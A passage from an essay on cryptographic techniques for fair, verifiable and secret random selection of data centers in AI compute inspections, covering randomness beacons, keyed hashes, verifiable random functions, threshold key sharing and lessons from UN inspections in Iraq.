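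*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a similar procedure for auditing secret test sets for AI models. The data owner commits to every item, names the current drand round and sends the commitment to several independent servers. Each server returns a signed receipt with the time of arrival. The drand output from two rounds after the named round determines the sample, and a server must reject any commitment that arrives too late for that round. In an experiment with three servers, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct round. When each server instead picked the next round by its own clock, a one-second spread in arrival times caused the servers to pick different rounds in about a third of trials.

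The receipts prevent a host from falsely claiming that it froze its list before the draw, as long as at least one of the required servers reports the correct time. In an inspection regime, the host, the inspectorate and a few other states could each run one of these servers.

The servers also help catch draws that the owner abandons. The owner can see the sample as soon as the round appears and, if it dislikes the result, pretend that it never registered the list. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for a sample of 100 from 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. A single draw misses all the bad items 35% of the time, but an owner who can make five hidden attempts and publish the best one avoids detection 88% of the time. They propose fixing the name of each audit in advance and having the auditor check the servers for what the owner registered under that name. If the owner does not complete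 that draw, the audit fails.

### Fix the fallback too

The statement must also specify what happens if the number never appears. Suppose it names NIST's noon pulse, with only "another pulse" as the fallback. A host that sees a missing chip in the noon sample can claim that its download failed and suggest whichever later pulse suits it. With twenty pulses to choose from, it has a 63% chance of finding a sample without a missing chip. An inspectorate that wanted to visit one particular site out of 40 would have a 95% chance of finding a suitable pulse within two hours, or within six minutes if the parties used quicknet.

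A failed download should not count as a missing pulse. NIST numbers its pulses consecutively and links each one to the one before it, so the first pulse after an outage proves whether a noon pulse exists.

Even a fixed fallback lets anyone who can cause an outage force a second draw. If the rule uses the 12:01 pulse whenever the noon pulse is missing, a NIST insider who sees the noon value early can suppress it. The first pulse after a long outage is a particularly poor fallback, because the beacon normally stores its local random value throughout the outage and the operator decides when to restart.

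With drand, the parties can wait for the round they named, since a delay doesn't change its value. If it hasn't appeared after, say, six hours, the statement could require them to cancel the draw, freeze a new list and roll dice instead. Nobody will know what the cancelled draw would have selected unless enough operators have colluded to compute the missing number.

### What combining beacons cures

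States that distrust each other's beacons could combine the beacons' outputs by XOR, as Bennett and Smolin propose in *Trust Enhancement by Multiple Random Beacons*. As with jointly generated numbers, one honest beacon is then enough to make the result unpredictable, provided that no beacon has access to the others' outputs before it publishes its own.

NIST's advance commitments are meant to stop the operator of the last beacon to publish from choosing the result. Suppose a US beacon and a Chinese beacon each publish a pulse at noon, containing an output and a commitment to the local random value they will reveal at 12:01. The user must receive both pulses within 45 seconds. At 12:01 both beacons reveal their local values, and the user checks these against the commitments. The seed is the hash of the two noon outputs, the two local values and the hash of the statement. An operator who waits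 to see the other's local value can't change its own, because it has already committed to it.

But it can still refuse to publish, and NIST's procedure then abandons the attempt. This is the same withholding problem as in commit and reveal. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum has a version of this problem, in which many participants take turns contributing to a shared random number. Each contribution is a BLS signature, so its owner can only publish it or withhold it. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain* (2025) points out that someone who controls the last k contributions can choose among 2^k results. A host that controlled the last three could choose among eight seeds and would have about a one in three chance of finding one that gives a clean sample of 59 chips.

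Combining beacons also makes outages more common. If each of three services works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all three work only 97% of the time. The existing services are not fully independent, so using all four would not give a state four separate reasons for trust. CURBy relies on NIST's laboratory and on drand, and the University of Chile helped found drand's League.

### Opening a contribution by force

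The inspectorate and the host can reduce their dependence on beacons by adding random numbers of their own. To keep either side from withholding its number, they can use time-lock encryption, which drand has supported on its main network since March 2023. Anyone can encrypt a message using the network's public key and the number of a future round. The signature that the operators publish for that round then decrypts the message.

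For a draw at noon, each side would encrypt its number to the round due at 12:05 and publish the encrypted version by noon. At 12:05 anyone could decrypt both numbers and compute the seed, even if one side no longer wanted to reveal its number. Unlike the timed commitments described earlier, this requires no long computation. A side might try to block the draw by encrypting nonsense, so the rule should count an invalid message as a string of zeros. As in commit and reveal, each message should also contain its sender's name.

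If enough drand operators colluded with the host, they could decrypt the inspectorate's number before noon, and the host could choose its own number to produce any seed it wanted. The two sides can prevent this by exchanging hashes of their encrypted messages before publishing the messages. The host could still refuse to publish its message after learning the result, but could not change the message.

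The network also has to keep running until the chosen round. drand (2023) reports that it launched an earlier time-lock network, fastnet, in March 2023 and later closed it because its signatures did not follow the standard. A message locked to a round after the closure could not have been decrypted. This risk hardly matters for a five-minute lock, but it would for a year's supply of numbers that the two sides had encrypted in advance.

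### The standing of the cryptography

The security of all these services depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice. If someone could find two inputs with the same hash, a host might prepare two lists with the same root and open whichever suited it. Anyone who could forge NIST's signatures could invent pulses. Someone who could compute drand's private key from its public key could predict every round and open every time-locked message undetected. A large quantum computer could compute that key, and could also forge the RSA signatures that NIST uses.

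Designers of new protocols still rely on these assumptions, although this does not prove them true. Karamuk and colleagues, writing in November 2026, assume that SHA-256 resists collisions and that drand's numbers stay unpredictable unless enough operators collude. *Beyond Leaderless*, from the same month, assumes that BLS signatures are hard to forge.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, and a computer checked the proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Neither result by itself breaks these hashes or signatures. An attacker could write the search for a hash's input as a 3-SAT problem, but it would have many thousands of variables, and an algorithm faster than exponential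 can still be far too slow at that size. Similarly, mathematicians have had faster-than-exponential methods for factoring for decades, and RSA users have responded with longer keys. Still, a widely held belief about hard problems can fail suddenly, so an agreement should specify in advance who can declare an algorithm unsafe and which one will replace it.

### The host can compute the site too

Even a perfect beacon releases its number to everyone at the same time. In a draw among 40 data centers, the host can apply the public rule to its own list and identify the chosen site in less than a second, while the inspectors may still be 12 hours away.

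## Keep the site secret and prove later that it was drawn fairly

The host can compute the site from a beacon number because it already knows everything else that goes into the draw. The inspectorate can prevent this by adding a secret key, a string of random bits that it fixes before the beacon number appears and discloses only when inspectors arrive at the site. NIST suggests this to users who want to keep even the beacon's operator from predicting their results.

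### A draw from 40 sites with a keyed hash

A keyed hash combines a secret key with an input. Anyone with the key can compute the output, which looks random to everyone else. The usual version, HMAC, produces a 256-bit output when used with SHA-256.

Suppose the inspectorate wants a team at one of 40 data centers at 8 a.m. on Tuesday and can reach any of them within 12 hours.

1. By 9 a.m. on Monday, the host publishes the root of its list, with the sites numbered from 1 to 40.
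2. By 10 a.m., the inspectorate generates a 256-bit key in private. It publishes the key's hash and a statement that sets out the rule and names the drand round due at 8 p.m.
3. At 8 p.m., drand publishes the number for that round.
4. The inspectorate computes the HMAC of the number and the statement under its key. Suppose the first byte is 206. Dividing by 40 leaves 6, which selects site 7, because a remainder of 0 selects site 1. (The rule discards bytes of 240 or more, which would favor the first 16 sites.)
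5. The team leaves for site 7.
6. At 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the team leader hands over the key. The host hashes it, compares the result with Monday's hash, repeats step 4 and gets site 7.

The host's check takes less than a second, so the host can reasonably insist on doing it before it lets the team in. The agreement should allow inspectors to watch the exits in the meantime, because the host could otherwise prolong the check while it moves something out.

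### What each side could try alone

The inspectorate can't choose which site is drawn, because it committed to its key ten hours before the beacon number existed. Once the number appears, it and the key determine exactly one site, and each of the 40 sites had the same chance of being drawn.

This fails if the inspectorate can choose among several keys. If it posted 28 hashes in obscure places and later pointed to the most convenient one, it would have a 51% chance of being able to justify a visit to a site it had already picked. The agreement should therefore accept only one numbered commitment per visit, posted in one agreed place. The timestamp servers that Karamuk and colleagues use for lists would also work for keys.

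The inspectorate could also, in effect, get a second key by claiming that the selected site is out of reach. NIST warns that a secret value makes it harder to handle failures, such as a selected item that turns out to be unavailable. The statement can specify that the next byte selects a replacement if, for example, a storm closes the only airport near site 7. But if the inspectorate alone decides when a site is out of reach, its chance of getting to a particular site rises from 2.5% to 4.9%. When the host receives the key at the second site, it can see that site 7 came first and ask for evidence of the storm.

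The host can't predict the site without the key. It has the key's hash, but it can't guess 256 random bits, so it would have to steal the key or tamper with the machine that generated it.

The host also can't steer the draw by changing its list, because even after 8 p.m. it can't see what effect a change would have. The list still has to be final before then, in case the host has obtained the key.

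### What they could do together

If the beacon's operator tells the inspectorate in advance which number will appear at 8 p.m., the inspectorate can try keys until one selects the site it wants, which takes 40 tries on average. It then publishes the hash of that key and follows every later step correctly, so neither the host at the gate nor anyone who checks the transcript finds anything wrong.

The host can prevent this by adding a random value to the draw. It publishes the value's hash by 10 a.m. on Monday and reveals the value just after drand's number appears, and the inspectorate includes the value in the HMAC. Even if the inspectorate knows drand's number in advance, it doesn't know the host's value when it chooses its key, so it can't tell which site a key will select.

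If the host revealed its value before 8 p.m., a beacon operator able to choose among several numbers, as NIST's staff could, might pick one to suit the inspectorate. If the host didn't have to commit to a value beforehand and had stolen the key, it could wait for the beacon number and then choose a value that sent the team somewhere harmless.

*An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading* (2020) proposes that the inspected side contribute in a similar way. A country submits a full list of firms, and the country and an international verifier each commit to a random value. The sum of the two values, modulo the length of the list, selects a firm for verification. The country and the verifier then remove that firm from the list and repeat the draw until they have selected enough firms. The country learns each firm's name as soon as the verifier does, which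 is unacceptable for an inspectorate that still has to send a team.

The table shows what different groups could achieve. It does not cover draws that the inspectorate secretly discards, which a later check of the transcripts has to detect.

| Who works together | Key and beacon number only | With the host's committed value |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate and beacon operator | Can choose the site | Cannot choose the site |
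| Host and beacon operator | Cannot choose or predict the site | Cannot choose or predict the site |
| Host and an inspector who has the key | Know the site once the number appears | Know the site, and can force a redraw if refusal has no penalty |
| Inspectorate and host | Cannot choose the site | Can force a redraw if refusal has no penalty |
| Inspectorate, host and beacon operator | Can choose the site | Can choose the site |

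A host gains nothing by colluding with the beacon's operator. Even if it learned the number a week early, or picked the number itself, the HMAC would still look random to it because it doesn't know the key.

A corrupt inspector is much more useful to the host, because the inspector can reveal at 8 p.m. on Monday that the team is coming to site 7. The host then has 12 hours to fill the empty racks. The two of them still can't influence the draw, because the key and the host's value were both final before the beacon number appeared.

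The host's own value then becomes a risk as well. A host with the key knows which site was drawn before it opens its value, so it can refuse to open it when it dislikes the site. Refusing gives no such control to a host without the key, which has to decide blindly. If each refusal leads to one redraw, the chance that 18 visits a year include a particular hidden site falls from 37% to about 1%. As in any commit-and-reveal scheme, the agreement should treat a missed opening as a serious breach.

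Alternatively, the host could encrypt its value with drand's time-lock encryption, so that anyone can decrypt it shortly after 8 p.m. The inspectorate would then have to commit to its key before the host published the encrypted value, in case drand's operators decrypted the value early and passed it on.

A third country would worry that the inspectorate and the host may collude. Between them they know the key and the host's value, but they fixed both before the beacon number appeared, so they can't steer the draw to a compliant site. This is the main reason to include a beacon. If the inspectorate and the host only needed protection from each other, the key and the host's value would be enough. A third country that also distrusts the beacon can commit to a value of its own and open it when the host does, although the team may then have to wait for one more opening before it knows where to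 go.

### One key for several visits

If an inspectorate with 18 visits a year commits to a single key in January and uses it for all of them, the host receives that key at the gate on the first visit. The host can then compute the site of each of the other 17 visits as soon as the beacon publishes, up to 12 hours before the team arrives. If the inspectorate has already drawn several sites for one tour, revealing the key at the first site reveals the whole route.

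Using a separate key for each visit solves this. In January the inspectorate generates 18 keys and publishes a numbered hash of each, or the root of a Merkle tree containing the hashes. It then reveals one key at each visit. The host learns nothing about the other keys from those it has seen, provided that the inspectorate generated each one independently.

Opening a key also lets the host see the results of earlier draws made with it. If the inspectorate used the key to draw a site last month but never sent a team, the host can now see which site it was. This is useful for accountability, but the inspectorate may have postponed the visit for a legitimate reason and may still want to keep the site secret.

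### Proving one result without giving up the key

The owner of a secret key can prove an output by publishing the key, but then anyone can compute all the other outputs. In *Verifiable Random Functions* (1999), Micali, Rabin and Vadhan set out to let the owner prove one output while keeping the rest unpredictable.

A verifiable random function (VRF) uses a secret key and a matching public key. The owner computes an output and a proof from the secret key and an input, and anyone can check both against the public key. The public key serves as the commitment because it ties the owner to exactly one output for each input.

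The inspectorate would publish its public key once, at the start of the year. For each visit, the function would take as input the beacon number, the host's value, the statement and the visit number, and its output would select the site by the same rule as before. At the gate, the team leader would hand over the output and the proof but keep the secret key. The host could check that the function selected site 7 but would learn nothing about the next visit.

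Before VRFs, the owner could commit to an ordinary key and then prove that the output came from it with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Micali and colleagues objected that this needs either a conversation between the two sides or a shared random string that both trust. If the owner picks a bad string, it may be able to prove false outputs, and if the checker picks a bad one, the proof may leak the key. A VRF needs neither the conversation nor the shared string.

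### How a VRF proof works

Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues describe two types of VRF in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, a 2023 specification from a research group linked to the IETF. One type uses points on an elliptic curve. Its steps also work on a small scale with remainders after division by 23 instead of curve points.

Suppose the inspectorate's secret key is 5. The public key is 2^5 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The inspectorate hashes the input to a number, say 3, and raises it to the power of the secret key. This gives 3^5 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The inspectorate then hashes 13 to get the output that selects the site.

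The inspectorate now has to prove that the same power turns 2 into 9 and 3 into 13, without revealing that the power is 5.

1. It picks a number that it will use only once, say 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 and 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12.
2. It hashes 16 and 12 together with the public values to get a challenge, say 7.
3. It computes 4 + 7 × 5 = 39 and keeps the remainder after division by 11, which is 6. (Powers of 2 and 3 repeat every 11 steps here, so only that remainder matters.)
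4. The proof consists of 13, 7 and 6.

The host computes 2^6 / 9^7 and 3^6 / 13^7, dividing modulo 23, and gets 16 and 12. It hashes them with the public values and gets the challenge 7 again, so it accepts the proof. If the inspectorate had raised 3 to some other power, the check could succeed for only one of the 11 possible challenges. The inspectorate can't choose the challenge, because it comes from a hash of the numbers in step 1. Real challenges have 128 bits, and a proof takes about 80 bytes, so it would fit in a printed barcode.

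The one-time number must stay secret and never repeat. Suppose the inspectorate uses 4 again at its next visit, where the challenge is 2. The last number in that proof is 4 + 2 × 5 = 14, which leaves 3 after division by 11. The host subtracts the two proofs and finds that (7 − 2) times the secret key must leave 6 − 3 = 3 after division by 11. Only 5 fits, so the host now has the secret key for every remaining visit. Goldberg and colleagues avoid this by computing the one-time number from the secret key and the input, so that different inputs give different numbers.

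### Keys that the inspectorate makes for itself

Each input must have only one output that the inspectorate can prove. Otherwise, the inspectorate could arrive at any of several sites and prove that the site was drawn. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) formalizes this requirement as unique provability. For any input and any public key, even one made dishonestly, at most one output has a valid proof. The requirement must cover dishonestly made keys because the inspectorate makes its own key.

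The other type of VRF in the specification by Goldberg and colleagues, based on RSA, does not meet this requirement. Its proof is a number that gives the hashed input when raised to a public power, modulo the product of two secret primes. With a badly chosen modulus, several numbers can pass. For example, if the modulus is 91 and the power is 3, then 1, 9 and 16 all give 1, so all three would be valid proofs for the same input, and each could lead to a different site. Without the factors of the modulus, an outsider can't easily tell such a key from a sound one. The specification forbids using this type where the key's owner may be an adversary, unless future versions add further checks.

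The elliptic-curve version does have unique outputs for any public key, as long as the host takes the curve and its base point from the published standard and not from the inspectorate. The host also has to switch on an optional check of the public key. In the small example, a secret key of 0 would turn every input into 1, so every draw would select the same site and still have a valid proof. The check rejects such keys. With the check on, the output looks random however the owner made the key, provided the input is unpredictable. The beacon number and the host's value make the input unpredictable.

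According to *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026), Giunta and Stewart have since made this property precise by defining an "unbiasable" VRF, and they proved that several practical designs meet the definition. Brandt later built one without assuming that a hash function behaves like a perfectly random function.

If a tampered machine generates a key for the inspectorate that the host already knows, the host can compute each site as soon as the inspectorate can. The inspectorate cannot detect this by checking the public key, because the key looks normal and every proof is valid.

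For 18 visits a year, separate keys with a keyed hash are probably the better choice. Diplomats can follow the method more easily, and it doesn't expose a public key. Someone with a large quantum computer could work out a VRF's secret key from its public key and predict every site, but no known quantum method would make it practical to recover a random 256-bit key from its hash. A thief who steals one of the separate keys learns only one site. A VRF makes more sense when the inspectorate makes many draws or can't say in advance how many it will need.

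### Splitting the key among officials

With either method, a single official who holds the key can sell the host every site the method selects. Giving copies to more people protects against losing the key but makes a leak more likely. Suppose each of five officials independently has a 2% chance of working for the host. The risk of a leak is then 2% if one of them holds the key and 9.6% if all five have copies.

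Threshold secret sharing, which Syta and colleagues use to recover missing contributions to a random number, works much better. If any three of the five officials can rebuild the key but two can learn nothing about it, the host needs three corrupt officials to get the key, and the risk of a leak falls to about 1 in 13,000. The key can also be rebuilt if any two shares are lost. Requiring all five shares would lower the risk of a leak further, but if each official had a 2% chance of being unreachable on the day, nearly one draw in ten would fail.

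The calculation assumes that the officials are corrupt independently of each other. Five colleagues from one ministry who share a boss and a computer network offer much less protection than five officials from different countries.

If one official generates the whole key and then splits it, that official has seen it. To avoid this, each of the five can generate a separate random number, publish its hash, and give shares of the number to the other four as a backup. The key for the visit is the hash of all five numbers together, so it doesn't exist until someone combines them.

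The team leader should combine the officials' numbers after the beacon number has appeared. Each official sends the team leader an encrypted number, and nobody at headquarters needs to learn the site. The rebuilt key works for only one visit, so the team leader can safely give it to the host at the gate.

A VRF key has to last for many visits, so nobody should ever reassemble it from its shares. *Efficient Construction of (Distributed) Verifiable Random Functions* (Dodis, 2002) gives a method for several parties to compute a VRF together. Each official applies a share of the key to the input and sends the partial result to the team leader, who combines the results as drand's users combine partial signatures. The team leader learns the site and can prove that the VRF selected it, but never has the key.

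### Drawing as late as travel allows

Splitting the key makes a leak less likely, and drawing the site shortly before the visit leaves the host less time to act on one. Even a corrupt inspectorate can't warn the host about a site before the beacon number exists, unless the beacon's operators are corrupt too. In the example, the number appears 12 hours before the visit.

The inspectorate can shorten the 12 hours by sending the team into the country first, as New START did. Suppose the team lands in the capital on Monday evening and can reach any of the 40 sites from there within four hours. The statement can then name the 4 a.m. beacon round for an 8 a.m. arrival. If a corrupt inspector has the key, the host gets four hours' warning. The host could still return 500 missing chips in that time if they were an hour's drive away, but not if it had shipped them abroad.

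In a large country, the inspectorate can draw the site in two stages. Suppose the 40 sites lie around four airports, ten near each. A beacon number published 12 hours before the visit selects the airport. A second number, published after the team has landed and perhaps two hours before it reaches the site, selects one of the ten sites nearby. If some airports have more sites nearby than others, the first stage has to weight each airport by its number of sites, or sites near the airports with fewer will be visited too often.

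When the plane lands, the host can still see which region the team is in, and each site there now has a one in ten chance of a visit. A host with a violation at one of those sites may clean it up just in case. Drawing the site late also requires vehicles, interpreters and equipment wherever the team might need them, so how much time the inspectorate can save depends more on its transport than on its cryptography.

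### The same idea in other lotteries

*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2012 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, applies the construction to airport security. Officers want to search a random 5% of travelers. In the morning they commit to a secret number, then roll dice in public and add the two numbers to get the day's key. The public dice take the place of the beacon. A public function of the key and a traveler's name determines whether the officers should search that traveler. In the evening they reveal the secret number, and every traveler can check the decision. The method lets someone who was searched unfairly prove it the next day, but it doesn't prevent the search.

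A commenter on the post pointed out that someone who goes through the checkpoint without a search can go around and come back with a weapon, because the same name and key give the same answer all day. The post's author suggests including the time in the calculation or always searching people who return. For inspections, including the visit number in the input has the same effect, because it gives every site a new chance of being selected each time.

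The checkpoint also suggests a way to hide the date of a visit. In the example with 40 sites, the host knows that a team is coming because the statement names a beacon round and the host has to open its value that evening. The inspectorate could instead hold a draw every day and let most draws select nothing. If the rule picks a number from 1 to 800 and only the numbers up to 40 stand for sites, each day has a 5% chance of a visit, which gives about 18 visits a year. The host would open one value every evening without knowing which draws had selected a site. With a VRF, the inspectorate could later prove that the draws on the other days selected none. The number of visits a year would usually vary between about 10 and 26, so the treaty would have to limit the average. Under a fixed cap of 18, the inspectorate would run out of visits early in many years, and the host would face none for the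 rest of the year.

Another commenter asked about a secret list of people whom officers always search. The author suggested putting the names in a Merkle tree and publishing the root, so that officers could later show whether a given person was on the list without revealing the rest. An inspectorate could use this method to combine random visits with visits based on its own suspicions. For example, it could reserve four of its 18 visits for sites it chooses and commit to those sites beforehand. At the gate, it could prove that the site was one of the four without revealing the others.

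*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to official decisions in general. Its main example is the US lottery that grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The lottery software takes random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can rerun a draw to check it. In the lottery for fiscal year 2012, the State Department initially announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants also suspect that the US government favors its friends, and winners may face reprisals at home as supposed collaborators.

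Under the redesign, the State Department would commit to its software and to every application before the draw. The seed could combine a secret value the department had committed to, random numbers from outside organizations or a public ceremony, and data identifying each application. A zero-knowledge proof would then show, without publishing anyone's application, that running the committed software on the committed applications produced the announced winners.

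The identifying data protect against a trick that Kroll and colleagues call shopping for random values. If an official uses one seed for a series of decisions, the order of the decisions determines who gets which random number. An inspectorate that drew sites for five countries in turn could try a country in each of the five positions, which would raise its chance of selecting a particular site there from 2.5% to 12%. Including the country's name in the input gives each country its own result, whatever the order.

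They also consider an official who never opens a commitment. Observers can see that something is wrong, but they can't tell whether the official lost the secret, committed to nonsense or is hiding an embarrassing result. They suggest that an oversight body could assume the worst, as US courts may do when a party destroys evidence. Likewise, a host could assume that a team arriving without a valid key chose the site itself.

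For tax audits, Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* proposes using a VRF for a different purpose. The US tax agency had selected both James Comey and Andrew McCabe, former leaders of the FBI, for a rare audit that is supposed to be random. The chance of selection was about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 30,000, and the agency had no way to show that selecting both men was a coincidence. In the proposal, the agency runs each taxpayer's identity through a VRF and publishes the list of outputs. A public seed selects from this list, and each selected taxpayer privately receives the proof for their output. The proposal uses a VRF because it gives each person only one output, whereas with salted hashes the agency could enter the same person many times using different salts.

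The same technique could show other countries that a draw was fair without telling them which data center it selected, which would be useful if the host wanted to keep its data centers' locations confidential. But Educated Guesswork points out that outsiders can't see whether the agency left someone off a disguised list, and warns that nobody had reviewed the design.

### Who has used it

No inspection or audit body appears to have used the full construction. *Achieving transparency in public decision making processes via verifiable Randomness*, a University of Chile thesis, reports the closest case, a working prototype built with Chile's main public audit agency. The prototype uses beacon numbers to make verifiable random selections. The thesis extends the method to private data but doesn't cover inspections where a team has to travel while the selection stays secret.

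The parts are already in wide use. Software developers have relied on HMAC since the 1990s. The cryptocurrencies Algorand and Cardano use VRFs to choose who adds the next batch of transactions. Each participant learns privately whether the function has picked it and publishes a proof only when it acts, so attackers don't know in advance whom to target. An inspectorate would need the same secrecy and later proof, along with rules for closed airports, late openings and lost keys. It should test those rules in exercises before relying on them in a real dispute.

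### A fair draw can still leak

The proof at the gate shows that nobody steered the draw to site 7, but it can't rule out that someone warned the host. If the team leader texts the host at 8:01 p.m. on Monday, the key still matches its hash, the HMAC still selects site 7, and the transcript is identical to that of an honest visit.

Lotteries have had this problem too. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of the association behind Hot Lotto, a game sold in several US states, who installed software on the computer that ran the drawing and used information from it to buy winning tickets. A court convicted the employee, but a player who checked a ticket against the published numbers would have had no reason to suspect anything.

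Even occasional leaks make inspections much less effective. Suppose a sample of 59 chips has a 95% chance of exposing a site with 5% of its chips missing. If the host gets a warning before one visit in four and fills the racks in time, the chance falls to 71%. The inspectorate could not tell from its records which visits the host had known about.

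## Reach the site without revealing it

Even if no inspector is corrupt, a host may get a warning by watching the team travel. Between the draw at 8 p.m. and the arrival at 8 a.m., the inspectorate has to bring the team into the host's country, drive it to the site and perhaps put it up in a hotel. The host can watch all of this, and much of what it sees may help it narrow down which of the 40 sites the team will visit.

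| What the host can see | What it may give away |
|---|---|
| Visa applications | The date, the inspectors' names and, from the names, their fields |
| Team specialties | The type of site, if an expert on liquid cooling comes along |
| Flights and point of entry | The region |
| Equipment at customs | The make of chip the team expects to test, and roughly how many |
| Requests for escorts | The arrival time, and whether the site is military |
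| Hotel and vehicle bookings | The town and the length of the drive |
| Calls and messages | The site itself, if the host can read them |
| Interpreters, drivers and cleaners | Anything they overhear |

Some hosts have worked hard to collect such details. Charles Duelfer, who led the US-run search for banned weapons in Iraq in 2004, found that Iraqi counterintelligence had run more than 40 businesses to gather information on foreign visitors. His report's list includes hotels, restaurants, travel services and souvenir shops (quoted in Washington Times, 2004). A state could now learn much of the same from airline bookings and phone location records.

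### What one airport gives away

Suppose inspectors reach 12 of the 40 sites from one airport and the other 28 from three others. If the team always flies to the airport nearest its site, landing at the first airport raises the chance of a visit at each of those 12 sites from 1 in 40 to 1 in 12, and rules out a visit to the other 28 that day. If the team also includes a cooling specialist and only three of the 12 sites use liquid cooling, the chance at each of those three rises to 1 in 3.

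Even a 1 in 12 chance of guessing the site helps a cheating host, because it knows where it is cheating and needs to clean up that site only when a visit there is possible. Without any clues, it would have to do this for all 18 visits a year. If the site is one of the 12, it has to do so only when a team lands at that airport, which happens 5.4 times a year on average. If it can also rely on the cooling clue, the number falls to about 1.4. In each case the host passes every inspection, provided that it finishes in time, so a partial leak mainly reduces how often it has to clean up.

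### Iraq in the 1990s

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had the right to inspect any site without notice. Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that Iraqi agents found out where inspectors were going by bugging their hotel rooms, conference rooms and offices, listening to their radio frequencies and tapping their telephones.

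Iraq also placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad organization. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan and met the head of UNSCOM. According to an account in *Der Spiegel* that Tucker cites, Kamel refused to talk in front of the UN interpreter, whom he recognized as one of his own agents.

For sites far from Baghdad, the inspectors needed helicopters, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice to stand down its air defenses. The inspectors tried to hide their destination by declaring a large block of airspace. But Iraq could still see whether a site it wanted to protect lay inside the block, just as a host can see which airport a team has used.

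Tucker reports that inspectors arrived unannounced at several suspect sites and found them cleared out. Iraq had also removed evidence before some of the earliest visits. Two weeks before the first biological team came to the Salman Pak laboratory in August 1991, Iraqis tore down the buildings that housed fermenters and an aerosol test chamber, bulldozed the site and covered it with fresh dirt.

Iraq could also move heavy equipment with inspectors close by. In June 1991, it was hiding calutrons, machines that enrich uranium using electromagnets 4.5 meters across. An IAEA team glimpsed them on flatbed trucks, but Iraqi officials kept the team out of the barracks where the trucks had gone. By the time the inspectors got in, the trucks had left. US satellite intelligence led the team to another military base, where it arrived as the trucks were driving out. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots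 when the inspectors gave chase. An AI server is much easier to move than a calutron, and a crated one looks like any other crate on a truck.

It is harder to say how often Iraq had a warning. *Disarming Iraq* (Phillips, 2002) cites a panel of former inspectors who concluded that only about six of UNSCOM's 260 inspections surprised the Iraqis. That figure is the panel's judgment, and Phillips was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to argue against reviving this kind of inspection.

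The inspectors also had no sure way to tell a site that Iraq had cleared from one that had never held anything. Duelfer (2010) writes that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of these weapons when US forces occupied Baghdad in 2003. A former IAEA inspector recalls in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that by 1998 there was general agreement that the programs were dead. So although there is good evidence that Iraq spied on the inspectors, some of the sites they found empty in the later 1990s had probably always been empty.

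### A surprise visit with an appointment

Inspections resumed on November 27, 2002, under the IAEA and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), UNSCOM's successor. Three days later, an IAEA team visited Um Al Maarik, a military-industrial company south of Baghdad. The visit was meant to be unannounced, but the company's director said he had received an hour's notice.

The Independent's *Security blow as base chief is tipped off* reports that a UN spokesman at first had no idea how the Iraqis had known. A senior UN official suggested that the Iraqi escorts, who followed the UN vehicles without knowing the destination, had guessed it from the direction of travel and alerted the company.

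The timing doesn't fit that theory. According to Iraq's log of the day, published by the United Nations (2002), the team left its base at 8:22 a.m. and reached the site at 9:00. If the director had an hour's notice, it came about 20 minutes before the team left.

*How a 'leak' turned out to be an own goal* (Sengupta, 2002) reported that the UN admitted late that night that it had told the Iraqis itself. According to a note in the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections Press Briefing in Baghdad, 30 November 2002* (2002), the team had notified the company that two technicians would review the state of its video surveillance. The IAEA had also asked a second company, Al Qa Qaa, to help remove an air sampler. The note adds that inspectors gave warning only for this kind of work on monitoring equipment.

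The UN's explanations were not entirely consistent. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the spokesman first said the director heard the day before, and that the appointment was about an air sampler. The later statement said it was about video surveillance and didn't say when notice was given, so the director's hour remains unexplained. Still, the UN's admission suggests that an ordinary maintenance appointment alerted the director, which would not have required a spy or a hidden microphone.

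AI inspections could easily repeat this mistake. If an inspectorate installs monitoring devices in data centers, such as the network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, its technicians will need appointments to service them. Banning appointments at all 40 sites for a day after every draw is safer than having an official check each appointment against the selected site, because the official would have to know the site and the staff who apply the ban would not.

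### The inspectors' own lessons

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes a constant conflict between secrecy and coordination. UNSCOM's teams tried to keep their targets secret, but they had to share a limited number of vehicles, medics, translators and helicopters, which they usually arranged at weekly meetings. Sometimes two teams arrived at the same site at once, or a team reached a site it thought was new and found that colleagues inspected it regularly. UNMOVIC recommends that one planning division run all field operations.

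This would prevent such embarrassments, but the division would know every destination. With random selection, the planners can know less. Before the draw, they can book the same vehicles, interpreters and supplies for every trip, enough for the most distant site.

The UN inspectors encrypted some of their messages between Baghdad and New York and sent extremely sensitive material by messenger. UNMOVIC says staff occasionally swept the Baghdad offices for listening devices, but The Independent reported in 2002 that the inspectors could not sweep their headquarters and had to hold confidential discussions outdoors. The UNMOVIC account covers both periods of inspection, so the sweeps may have happened at other times.

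UNMOVIC used encryption to keep Iraq from reading its messages and accepted that the states with the best codebreakers might still read them. An AI inspectorate can't accept that risk, because the United States and China would be among its most important hosts. It would be safer not to transmit the site's name at all. If several officials hold parts of the key, as described earlier, the team leader can combine the parts after landing and compute which site was selected on a machine that has never been online.

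### What a host can do in the remaining hours

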